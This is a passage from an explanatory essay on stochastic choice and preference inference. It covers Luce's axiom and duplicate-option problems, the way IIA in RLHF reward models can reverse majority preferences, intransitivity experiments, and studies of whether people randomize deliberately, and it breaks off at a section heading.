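A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well by assuming that the learner's last action was the best one, but can't reliably learn anything about the other actions. Suppose Alice has gone to the first bar every evening since she moved to town. This is optimal if all the bars are equally good, and also if the first bar is worth 1 and the others nothing. However long the observer watches her, they can't tell these cases apart.

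The other kind of learner follows the softmax rule throughout, while its estimates of the rewards become more accurate. An observer can then recover the rewards from the frequencies p(a) with the formula

R(a) = (1/β) · [ln p(a) − average of ln p] + σ/n

where *n* is the number of options and σ is the sum of their rewards, which the observer has to fix in advance. With σ = 0 and β = 1, Alice's 44, 36 and 20 give rewards of 0.33, 0.13 and −0.46.

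Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks over time if the learner's errors do. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, a hundred times as many observations reduce the bound on the observer's average error roughly tenfold. The bound is much weaker when the learner rarely chooses some options.

An observer can therefore learn more about Alice's preferences if she keeps going to the worse bars than if she learns to avoid them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues doubt that the softmax learner is a realistic model of human limitations, because it eventually has to estimate the rewards perfectly but still doesn't always choose the best option.

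## Whether choice probabilities survive a change of menu

Alice's 55% describes how she chooses when exactly two bars are open. If choice probabilities are the basic description of her preferences, something about them should stay the same when the menu changes but her tastes don't. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of two options' probabilities stays the same. Simple examples and experiments on people give reasons to doubt this.

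### A bar with two names

Suppose the second bar adds another door and lists itself in the town guide under two names, but changes nothing inside. Luce's axiom implies that Alice's probability of going to the first bar falls from 55% to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45 + 0.45), or 38%. With ten names for the second bar, it would fall to 11%. But we would expect her to keep going to the first bar on 55% of evenings and to divide the rest between the second bar's doors.

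Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example compared a Debussy quartet with two versions of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors, but most later writers use buses. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who see this as the main shortcoming of Luce's model, use a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. Suppose a traveller who is offered any two of these picks each half the time. Luce's axiom then implies that the traveller picks each a third of the time when all three are available. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus should take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, so the ratio of train to red bus rises from 1 to 2.

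This is awkward for Tolpin and Dobkin's translation of probabilities into rewards. If Alice goes to the first bar 55% of the time and through each of the second bar's two doors 22.5% of the time, the log-odds of the first bar against either door are 0.89, compared with 0.20 before. The second bar's reward has apparently dropped by 0.69, although its drinks and music are the same.

Pitis applies the objection to a language model that chooses among 11 responses of equal value, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the one distinct answer gets about 9%. Raising β doesn't change this, because the values are equal. At β = 1, the distinct answer would need a value higher than the others by ln 10, or about 2.30, to get half the probability.

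In one sense this does no harm, because every answer is equally good. But it matters if the probabilities are supposed to represent something, such as how many users prefer each answer, or if the agent values having options. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, a menu of two equally good answers is worth 0.69 more than either answer alone, and a menu of 11 is worth 2.40 more. Adding nine rewordings would therefore be worth 1.70 to the agent, more than eight times the gap between Alice's two bars.

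### How longer menus can reverse a learned reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between responses, a reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and developers then train the chatbot to get high scores. The reward model is usually based on the softmax rule, which implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how assuming IIA can reverse a majority preference.

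In their example, 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and nobody distinguishes between responses of the same kind. If people choose between one response of each kind, they divide 60 to 40, and the reward model correctly scores the majority's kind higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the menu instead has two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits its choices evenly, and the probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%. To fit these, the reward model has to score the minority's kind higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29.

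Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for this two-group population and a simple reward model. With enough data, training produces a chatbot that gives only the minority's kind of response if

majority's share of people < average share of its kind of response on mixed menus

where a mixed menu contains both kinds. On a mixed menu of two, the share of responses is always one half, so a majority is safe. But suppose the original chatbot writes the majority's kind of response 80% of the time. On mixed menus of four, this kind then makes up about 66% of the responses on average, so a 60% majority loses. As menus get longer, the threshold approaches 80%. The more often the original chatbot already writes what the majority wants, the larger the majority has to be. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, fails under the same condition.

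The researchers tested this with real text, using answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. To simulate annotators, the researchers asked GPT-4 to pick its favourite response from a menu. The prompt asked for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. These annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, however many GPT-4 responses the menu contained. The researchers then trained one reward model on 800 menus with one response from each system, and another on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. On new pairs, the first model predicted the annotators' choices about 70% of the time. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5 responses higher.

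This happens because, on the longer menus, each GPT-4 response gets about 23% of the choices, against 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response. The experiment shows that the failure can occur with real text and a neural network, but not how often it happens in practice, because it used simulated annotators and reported one question in detail. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw isn't pronounced in the most common procedure, which uses pairs.

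They suggest that developers could convert each choice from a longer menu into several pairwise choices. The obvious method, which counts the chosen response as beating every other response on the menu, doesn't help here. Each menu has one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, so GPT-4 gets one win over GPT-3.5 when an annotator picks one of its responses, but takes three losses when the annotator picks the GPT-3.5 response. Annotators pick a GPT-4 response in 70 of 100 menus, so GPT-4 wins 70 comparisons against GPT-3.5 and loses 90. Showing annotators the pairs separately would avoid the problem.

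Choice probabilities from pairs can also mislead. Inclusive learning, another method that Xu and colleagues examine, is meant to make a chatbot's responses reflect the variety of people's preferences. This is close to what a probability-first theorist might want. In the example, the chatbot should produce the majority's kind of response 60% of the time and the other kind 40%. But the method fits the odds between individual responses, so each response of the majority's kind becomes 1.5 times as probable as each response of the other kind. If there are 10 possible responses of each kind, the majority's kind gets 60% in total. If there are 10 of the majority's kind and 100 of the other, it gets only 15/115, or about 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one.

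### A third option that resembles neither

IIA can also fail without duplicates. Pitis gives an example with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a possible value for each option from its beliefs and picks the option with the highest value drawn. Option *a* is worth 2 or 5 and option *b* is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Option *c* is always worth 3.

| Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Choice from *a* and *b* | Choice when *c* is available |
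|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | 4 | *b* | *b* |
| 5 | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 5 | 4 | *a* | *a* |

The agent chooses *a* three times as often as *b* when *c* is unavailable, but only twice as often when *c* is available. All of the choices that go to *c* would otherwise have gone to *a*, because *a* sometimes wins with a low value and *b* never does. So a change in the ratio doesn't by itself show that an agent is irrational or that its beliefs about *a* and *b* have changed.

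### Regularity and the attraction effect

In the Thompson example, adding *c* lowers the probability of *a* from 75% to 50% and leaves *b* at 25%. The example therefore satisfies a weaker requirement called regularity, which is that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of an option already on it. *Testing for regularity and stochastic transitivity* (Batley and Hess, 2016) treats regularity as a necessary condition for random utility. It is necessary because an option that comes out best on a larger menu would also have come out best on a smaller menu containing it.

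People seem to violate regularity in the attraction effect, in which they choose an item more often after the menu gains an option that is plainly worse than that item but not plainly worse than the other. In an experiment Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported in 1992, one group chose between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the elegant pen and 52% the cash. Under the softmax rule, the reward for the cash was higher than the reward for the elegant pen by 0.58 in the first group and by only 0.12 in the second.

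With roughly a hundred people in each group, chance would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten, so this experiment is weak evidence by itself. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had already reported the effect in 1982, and many other researchers have found it since. But in 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it largely disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly instead of reading numerical descriptions. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn failed to produce it in most of their attempts. Huber and his colleagues replied that the effect should appear only when people notice that one option is plainly worse and don't already have a strong preference. The effect therefore seems real under some conditions, but less general than its fame suggests.

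Where the effect does occur, it is a problem for all three views of Alice. Random utility rules it out, whether the variation comes from noise, changing taste or differences between people. The cautious agent of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can violate regularity, but not in this way, because the agent ignores plainly worse options. A probability-first theorist has to say whether the preference for the pen is 36% or 46%.

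One possible reply is that the second pen provides information, since someone who knows little about pens might conclude from the comparison that the elegant one is good. Tolpin and Dobkin define preferences through choices under clairvoyance, and a chooser who already knew how good each pen was might not show the effect. Choice probabilities would then stay the same when the menu changes, but only for clairvoyant choosers, whom nobody can observe.

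Regularity can also fail because people are overwhelmed. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) models an agent who first selects some of the available options and then applies the softmax rule to those. The paper identifies choice overload with violations of regularity that make the agent worse off, and distinguishes two causes, limited attention and difficulty in telling options apart. For example, if twenty more bars opened and Alice often overlooked the first bar in the longer list, she might visit the second more often than before. A reward-first theorist can call these extra visits mistakes.

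### Circular choices

An experimenter who offers options two at a time also changes the menu with each new pair. If choices come from a single ranking plus occasional errors, they should be consistent across pairs. The usual requirement is weak stochastic transitivity, under which an agent that chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, each at least half the time, must also choose *x* over *z* at least half the time.

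Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known evidence against transitivity. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In a later version at 2007 prices, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in probability, so people might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The difference in probability between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so the same people might choose the better chance there, making their choices circular. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to such choices and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He concluded that people could have intransitive preferences.

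Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that rankings that change can produce a circle of majorities, as happened with Alice's three bars. In their example, a professor always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught, and she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

They prefer to test whether some distribution over rankings could produce the observed frequencies. If so, any three options must satisfy

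P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

This is the limit on Alice's circle of choices, rewritten, and the professor is exactly at the limit. For up to five options, meeting it for every triple is also sufficient. Suppose a second professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail the new test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1. Anyone who ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90% must rank A above C on at least 80%.

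When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, the choices of two fitted perfectly. The other six fell outside the limits, but only one was statistically significantly outside, and another was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also cite Iverson and Falmagne (1985), who found that, with the correct statistics, only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

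Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 818 choices, including practice and distractor choices, from three sets of gambles, two for cash and one for prizes such as film rentals. Of the 54 sets of data, two failed the test significantly, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three failures. According to *Risky decision making*, other recent attempts to replicate Tversky's findings also failed.

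This is good evidence that Tversky's experiment doesn't establish intransitive preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. Their preferences are never transitive, yet they choose each option half the time from every pair, just as they would if all six rankings were equally likely. An experimenter would have to look at which choices occur together, and not only at how often each occurs, to detect this. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a distribution over intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Their test rejected 77% of simulated alternatives drawn at random from outside the limits, but it would be less likely to catch a mild violation.

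The dispute continues. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) compared several models and sided with Tversky, but did not include distributions over rankings. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications using a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model predicts transitive or intransitive preferences depending on its parameters.

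Even within a single pair, the option a person chooses more often may not be the one they prefer more often. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulate someone choosing between $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. The person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, so that they prefer the certain $5 on 60% of occasions. The simulation also adds softmax noise to each choice. The utility gap between the options is larger when the person prefers the coin flip, so noise reverses those choices less often, and the person chooses the coin flip 53% of the time.

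### Adding structure

Economists have long had remedies for the bus problem. The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s, sorts similar options into groups called nests. The agent first chooses a nest and then an option within it. In the version that Pitis recommends for paraphrases, nest *k* has the value

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) · ln Σ exp(βₖqₐ)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The agent chooses the nest with a probability proportional to exp(μVₖ), then applies the softmax rule within it at βₖ. If μ is 1, the ten paraphrases and the one distinct answer divide the probability as follows.

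| βₖ within the nest of paraphrases | Probability of a paraphrase | Probability of the distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| Without limit | 50% | 50% |

The parameters also need limits, because the model can violate regularity if βₖ is lower than μ. For example, with μ = 1 and βₖ = 0.5, adding an identical second bus can raise the first bus's share from 10% to 15%.

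Correlated random utility has much the same effect. Suppose the traveller values the two buses and the train equally on average, with normally distributed variation. If all three values vary independently, the traveller takes the train a third of the time. This rises to 45% if the correlation between the two buses' values is 0.9, and to 50% if the buses always have the same value.

In all three cases the traveller chooses each option half the time from every pair. Pairwise choice probabilities therefore aren't enough to predict choice from all three options, and neither are average utilities. We also need to know which options resemble each other, and somebody has to supply that knowledge or estimate it from choices on larger menus. This is easy for buses of different colours but harder for text. A short answer and a long answer with the same content may be duplicates to one reader and quite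 different to another. As far as Pitis knows, using nested logit in RLHF is still an open research direction.

A probability-first theorist could avoid these assumptions by listing choice probabilities separately for every menu, but the list would not help predict choices from a new menu. A distribution over rankings is a better starting point. It handles the bar with two names, since the two doors are always next to each other in Alice's rankings, and it preserves regularity. But the theorist must then give up the claim that Alice's choice probabilities are basic, and ten bars already have more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

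Another approach assumes only that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) take this approach in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, and regard the softmax rule as a convenience that lacks support from psychological theory. Assuming less protects researchers from false precision but leaves some questions unanswerable. In one of their examples, a risk-seeking person and a risk-averse one choose among three gambles. Their utilities differ, but ranking the pairs of gambles by strength of preference gives the same order for both people, so the order of their choice probabilities can't distinguish them.

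Starting from rewards does not generally avoid this problem. If Alice has a fixed utility for each bar and independent softmax noise, she satisfies Luce's axiom, and giving the second bar an extra name cuts her visits to the first bar to 38%. The reward models in Xu and colleagues' experiment failed for this reason. Duplicates do not affect the choices of an agent that always takes the option with the highest utility, but its designer may already have learned the wrong utilities from people's choices. Debreu's objection therefore counts against Luce's axiom and the softmax rule, whether one starts from choice probabilities or from rewards. It still counts against Tolpin and Dobkin's conjecture, because the rewards they derive are log-odds, which change when a bar gets a second name.

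### Three changes to the menu

Pitis suggests checking IIA by choosing two options, adding or removing others, and seeing whether the log ratio of the two options' probabilities changes. For a program that reports its action probabilities, this takes a few calculations. With a person, it helps to add options for which the theories predict different results. Suppose Alice goes to the first bar 55% of the time and an experimenter adds one option to her menu.

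| Theory | A duplicate of the second bar | A copy of the first bar that is plainly worse | An unrelated third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule, β = 1 | First bar falls to 38% | Falls to 46% if the copy is worth 1 less | Falls |
| Random utility, with equal values for duplicates | Stays at 55% | Stays at 55% if the copy is worse every evening | Falls or stays the same |
| Cautious randomization | Stays at 55% | Stays at 55% | Can fall, stay the same or rise |

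An attraction effect would appear as a rise in the middle column, which none of these theories predicts. The experimenter should alternate the menus at random, so that a gradual change in Alice's taste isn't mistaken for an effect of the menu. If she ignores the second bar's extra name, the log of the ratio of the first bar's choice probability to either door's should rise by 0.69. With 200 evenings on each menu, the experimenter would detect a change of that size about 86% of the time.

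## Experiments on why people's choices vary

When Alice goes to one bar on Monday and the other on Tuesday, we can't tell why from her choices alone. The possible explanations lead to different predictions when experimenters control how people repeat a choice and what they pay to leave it to chance.

| Test | Error | Changing taste | Reward over histories | Deliberate randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
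| The same question several times in a row, announced in advance | No variation if people repeat their first answer; some if they judge afresh each time | No variation unless taste changes within seconds | No variation | Variation |
| Paying for a coin flip | Only by mistake | Never | Never | Sometimes, though people can also vary their own choices for free |
| Higher stakes | Less variation, if the noise stays the same size | No general change | No general change | Variation can continue |
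| Response times | Slow when the options are close in value | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Slow the first time, fast once the person has a plan |
| Serial dependence (whether one choice depends on the last) | None | Choices close together in time are alike, if moods last | A regular pattern | None, or alternation if the person keeps count |
| Dominated options (plainly worse than another on the menu) | Sometimes chosen | Never chosen | Never chosen | Never chosen by a cautious agent; sometimes chosen under the softmax rule |

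The predictions for rewards over histories, except serial dependence, apply to experiments like the ones below. In most of them, people choose between lotteries, learn no results until the end and receive money for one choice that the experimenter picks at random. People who choose a lottery without playing it can't tire of it the way Bob tires of eggs by eating them.

### Asking the same question three times in a row

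In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between lotteries that each paid one of four amounts with equal chances. Three of the ten questions had a dominated option, such as $4.90 for certain against $5.15 for certain. Three were "easy", meaning one lottery was clearly better without dominating the other, and four were "hard". In one hard question, one lottery paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal chances, and the other paid $2.25 half the time and otherwise $1.60 or $2.80.

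The students answered each question three times, far apart and without warning. In a later part of the experiment, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew this in advance. The researchers paid each student for only one answer, drawn at random from these two parts, so the students had no reason to spread their choices as an investor would.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Only 6% never varied their answers, and 23% varied them only when the repetitions were far apart. Nearly all the variation was in the hard questions. Between 33% and 51% of the students varied their answers on each hard question, compared with at most 6% on each of the others.

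If people's tastes last longer than a few seconds, changing tastes can't explain why people give different answers when asked the same question several times in a row. Response times suggest that the students weren't reconsidering their answers either. They took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as they took for repetitions of a question with a dominated option.

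But Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their data don't rule out random utility in general. They tested a version in which the utility function stays fixed while a question is repeated in a row. Random utility also predicts the variation if a person draws a new utility function each time, even for a question they know is the same. The drop from 90% to 71% also suggests that taste or error explains part of the variation when the repetitions are far apart.

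At the end, the researchers asked the students why they had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of those who had done so, 79% said it was deliberate and 12% said they had changed their minds. Most of those who varied deliberately mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." But only one answer counted, so varying couldn't give a better chance of a high payment than always choosing the lottery with the best chance of one. Some people may therefore vary on purpose because they misunderstand the problem, not because they prefer a mixture.

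### Paying for a coin and raising the stakes

Each question also came up once with a third option, which was to pay 5 cents and let a simulated coin choose. Twenty-nine percent of the students took this option at least once in the ten questions. An agent with random expected utility never would, because the coin flip is no better than the better of the two lotteries and costs money. Students could also have picked the coin by mistake, and 4% did so in a question with a dominated option, where no mixture could help them. The figure for the hard questions was 24%, so mistakes probably don't explain most of the coin choices.

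Agranov and Ortoleva then asked 26 students at the California Institute of Technology the hard question described above three times in a row, with ten times the money at stake. Half of them varied their answers, compared with 45% in the main experiment.

Noise of a fixed size can't easily explain this. If everyone in the main experiment picked the lottery they liked less 18% of the time, about 45% of them would vary over three choices. If they followed the softmax rule with utility proportional to money, multiplying the payments by ten would multiply the log-odds by ten, and only about one person in a million would vary. To explain the result, the noise would have to grow with the stakes, or some people would have to be almost exactly indifferent. But there were only 26 students, so the true share who vary could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and these students came from a different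 university.

People's choices also vary when no gambles are involved. When 47 students chose three times between receiving $12 today plus $10 in two weeks, or $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, 34% didn't always choose the same option. Another 57 students chose between $13 each for themselves and two others, or $17 for themselves, $27 for one of the others and $1 for the other, and 42% varied their choices.

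### How often people ask for a mixture

*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) later measured how close two options have to be before people want to mix them. Students saw a list of choices between a fixed coin flip for $20 or nothing and a guaranteed sum that rose from row to row. In each row they could choose either option or set the probability of getting each in steps of 10%.

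An expected-utility maximizer would mix in at most one row, where the two options were equally good. But 72% of the students mixed in more than one row, and on average these students mixed for all sums between $5.30 and $11.90, about half of the list. Agranov and Ortoleva mention that the students might not have known how to rank the options, in which case this range of sums would show where their preferences were incomplete or imprecise.

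These results count against the cautious model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which nobody strictly prefers to mix a lottery with a certain sum. The model also links randomizing to a bias towards certainty. In the earlier experiment, students who violated expected utility in the way Allais described varied their choices somewhat more often when the questions came in a row (a correlation of 0.22), but in the later one, students with a stronger bias towards certainty mixed less (correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3).

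In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked whether the same people randomize in different situations. They had 84 Ohio State University students make each choice 20 times on a single screen, and one of the 20 could count for payment. The students faced four kinds of question: bets with a dominated option, a risky bet against a certain $15, games against past players whose choices were known, and games against others in the room. The researchers counted a student as mixing if fewer than 18 of the 20 choices were the same. They found that 52% of the students mixed in all four kinds of question and 17% in none, so randomizing seems to be a fairly stable trait.

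Choosing a dominated option some of the time costs money on average. In one question, the better bet had an 80% chance of paying $25 and otherwise paid $5, while the worse bet had a 20% chance of paying $25 and otherwise paid $5. Students who mixed their choices took the better bet about 15.5 times out of 20, although each choice of the worse bet would cost them $12 on average if it counted. When another group faced the same question only once, 98% took the better bet.

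Agranov and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Students might wrongly expect a losing bet to be "due" for a win. When all 20 choices depended on a single draw, they mixed about as often as before.
- They might think that the researchers wanted variety. In an online version, a request to choose the same bet every time made no significant difference.
- They might fail to consider each choice by itself. When students chose one at a time and learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed on bets with a dominated option fell from 64% to 41%. For the risky bet against $15, there was no significant change.

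Some people therefore seem to mix dominated options by mistake and stop when they consider the choices separately, but this doesn't explain why people mix a risky option with a safe one.

The researchers also tested whether mixing could come from a ranking of the final probabilities. If so, a student who chose a 60% overall chance of $25 in one question should choose it again in any question that still offers it with fewer alternatives. When the better bet wins 80% of the time, mixing can give any overall chance from 20% to 80%. When it wins 75% of the time, the range narrows to 25% to 75%, which still includes 60%. In the comparisons that allowed this test, students violated the prediction 82% of the time.

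This rules out the cautious model and any other model in which people care only about the final probabilities. Agranov and colleagues find that a bonus for spreading one's choices fits better, though not perfectly. With such a bonus, people should take a risky bet more often when its chance of winning rises. Among the students who mixed in these questions, only 18% followed this pattern in all 15 comparisons, but the average student broke it in fewer than three. The researchers also call this explanation somewhat unsatisfying, because it amounts to assuming that people like to mix.

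### Strength of preference

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) argues that most inconsistency in people's choices comes from noise, and that their choices vary more when the options are close in utility because even a small error can then reverse the choice.

They begin with Agranov and Ortoleva's hard and easy questions. The average payments of the two lotteries differed by between $0.75 and $3 in the easy questions, and by at most $0.36 in the hard ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that the "hard" label predicted variation even after controlling for differences in utility. But the label and the differences are so closely related that this analysis can hardly separate their effects. Agranov and Ortoleva also chose the questions partly by how long people took to answer them in a pilot study, and people are known to take longer when options are close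 in value.

For a better test, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, including many with intermediate differences. The students chose from each pair four times, with the repetitions spread out. The researchers used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's utility function. Students were more consistent when the estimated utilities of the two lotteries were further apart, with a correlation of 0.71 across the pairs. Almost every student changed their answer on at least one pair, but on 81% of the pairs they gave the same answer all four times.

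The students then saw the 37 pairs again and could choose an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, so they could ask for any proportions that four separate choices can produce. They asked for a mixture 25% of the time, more often when the lotteries were close in utility. If their earlier choices had varied because they wanted this mixture, the proportions in the urn should have matched those in the earlier choices, but they matched in only 15% of these cases.

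Even if students chose at random according to their preferred mixture, their choices often wouldn't match it exactly. A student who wants a 50/50 mixture and tosses a mental coin for each of four choices will choose each lottery exactly twice only 37.5% of the time. For the mixtures that the students actually chose, independent tosses would give a match about 40% of the time, which is still far above 15%. The students had also given the same answer all four times in 61% of these cases, whereas independent tosses would produce this only 25% of the time. So the students' earlier choices weren't just random draws from the mixtures they later asked for.

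But students asked for a mixture more often on pairs where their choices had varied (51%) than on pairs where they hadn't (19%). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest a common cause, since options that are close in utility could lead people both to make errors and to welcome a coin flip.

Their second experiment tested this by halving all the payments, which brings the options closer together. Among 225 people online, the share of choices left to a free coin rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. This increase is statistically significant but small, and the results for the easy questions fit the explanation poorly. The share for those questions rose from 4.2% to 8.7%, even though their average payments still differed by more after halving than those in the unhalved hard questions, where the share was only 4.7%. Perhaps some people made less effort when there was less money to win.

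In the third experiment, 221 people online could use a coin at different prices. They used it in 11.9% of choices when it was free, 5.9% when it cost 10 pence and 3.8% when it cost 50 pence. About a quarter of them paid for a coin at least once, close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether to count people or choices. A quarter of the people is a substantial minority, but participants overall paid for a coin in only 4.5% of the choices where it had a price.

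Most participants noticed the repeated questions, and 84% of those who did said they had tried to be consistent. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, by contrast, 79% said they had varied their answers on purpose. But those students knew the repetitions were coming and had already varied their answers, and both facts probably contribute to the difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept announced repetitions in a row as convincing evidence that people like to randomize when they can obviously do so, but warn that the announcement might encourage it.

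Strength of preference doesn't fully explain why choices vary either. When the choice was between 103 and 98 tokens for certain, only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich varied their choice, although the utilities were close. If people added noise to each option's utility, they would often choose the 98 tokens. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that noise in a person's attitude to risk would not cause this mistake, because 103 tokens are better than 98 whatever that attitude is.

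Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question two other studies that seem to support deliberate randomization. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied applicants to German medical schools, who had to rank universities several times, and found that 14% submitted inconsistent rankings. In their classroom experiments, 28% of participants varied their answers to repeated questions, while 53% chose to randomize in another experiment that openly offered the option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think this difference is evidence against a close link between varying answers and choosing to randomize, although comparing separate experiments provides only weak evidence.

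In the other study, Shi and colleagues (2024) let people pay a small fee to choose an option themselves or have a computer choose at random for free. Seventy-eight percent left the choice to the computer at least once. But the researchers had adjusted the options to be nearly equally good for each person, and an expected-utility maximizer would also leave the choice to the computer if choosing was worth less than the fee.

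### Offering people their own mixtures

Someone who mixes two lotteries because they like the mixture better than either lottery should choose that mixture when they see it again. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested this with 900 people online. Participants could first mix two lotteries in steps of 10%. They then chose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made, and could mix these too.

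Suppose Alice makes a mixture of 70% A and 30% B and then has to divide the weight between A and this mixture. If 70/30 was the best mixture for her, she should put all the weight on the mixture. If the 70% instead reflects a noisy preference for A, then A is better than the mixture, and she should again put more than half of the weight on A.

Adeney compared the results with what random answers would produce. The table covers only cases where people made a real mixture in the first part.

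| How people made their mixtures | Fits a strict preference for the mixture | Fits noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| With a slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| With a slider, and told before the second part that their mixtures would reappear | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| By choosing between A and B ten times | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Random answers | 18.2% | 60% to 69% |

Adeney counted an answer as fitting a strict preference if it put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture. Without the reminder, fewer people did this than would have by answering at random, which is strong evidence that most of them were not looking for the best final probabilities. With the reminder, more people did this than chance would predict, so some may not have recognized their own mixtures. People also tended to avoid lotteries with more possible prizes, which could have put them off the mixtures.

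The evidence for noisy choice is weaker than it looks from the 76% figure, because well over half of all random answers would fit noisy choice too. The evidence also doesn't distinguish noise from a bonus for spreading one's choices. Suppose Alice follows the softmax rule because she values having a choice, as in Pitis's theory, and goes to the first bar 55% of the time. If she then chooses between the first bar and a 55/45 lottery over both bars, the gap in value between her options shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09, and she picks the first bar 52% of the time. Adeney would count this as noisy choice, although Alice is randomizing on purpose.

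Adeney's experiment and *Stable Randomization* both count against the cautious model, in which people want particular final probabilities. But neither rules out that people enjoy varying their choices.

### Recovering a ranking from response times

If people's choices are noisy, the option they choose more often may not have the higher average utility. Suppose Alice likes the first bar better by 1 on 55% of evenings and the second better by 10 on the other 45%. She goes to the first more often, but on average she likes the second better by 3.95. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) how response times can help identify the option with the higher average utility.

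They assume that people decide faster when one option seems much better at that moment. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing each bar, and let F₁(t) be the share of first-bar choices that Alice makes within *t* seconds, with F₂(t) for the second bar. Then the first bar has at least as high an average utility as the second if, for every *t*,

p₁ · F₁(t) ≥ p₂ · F₂(t)

The argument goes as follows.

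1. The left side is the share of all evenings on which Alice picks the first bar within *t* seconds. By assumption, these are the evenings when the first bar seems better by more than some amount *s*.
2. The right side is the share of evenings when the second bar seems better by more than *s*.
3. If the inequality holds for every *t*, then a lead of any given size is at least as common for the first bar as for the second.
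4. The average lead of the first bar over the second therefore can't be negative.

If Alice takes equally long over both choices, her 55% shows that the first bar is better on average, whatever the shape of the noise. But if she chooses the second bar within a second on 30 evenings and the first bar that quickly on only 20, the condition fails and we can't draw this conclusion. In the example with leads of 1 and 10, the fast choices would all be for the second bar.

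Response times are a second source of evidence about rewards, so this method answers part of Tolpin and Dobkin's complaint that we can observe a reward only through the choices it is supposed to explain. But the method assumes that an average utility exists and that speed depends only on how far apart the options seem. It wouldn't work for someone who is carrying out a plan to vary their choices. When Agranov and Ortoleva's students repeated a hard question in a row, they took about 2 seconds, which probably had more to do with moving the mouse than with their preferences.

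### Whether one choice depends on the last

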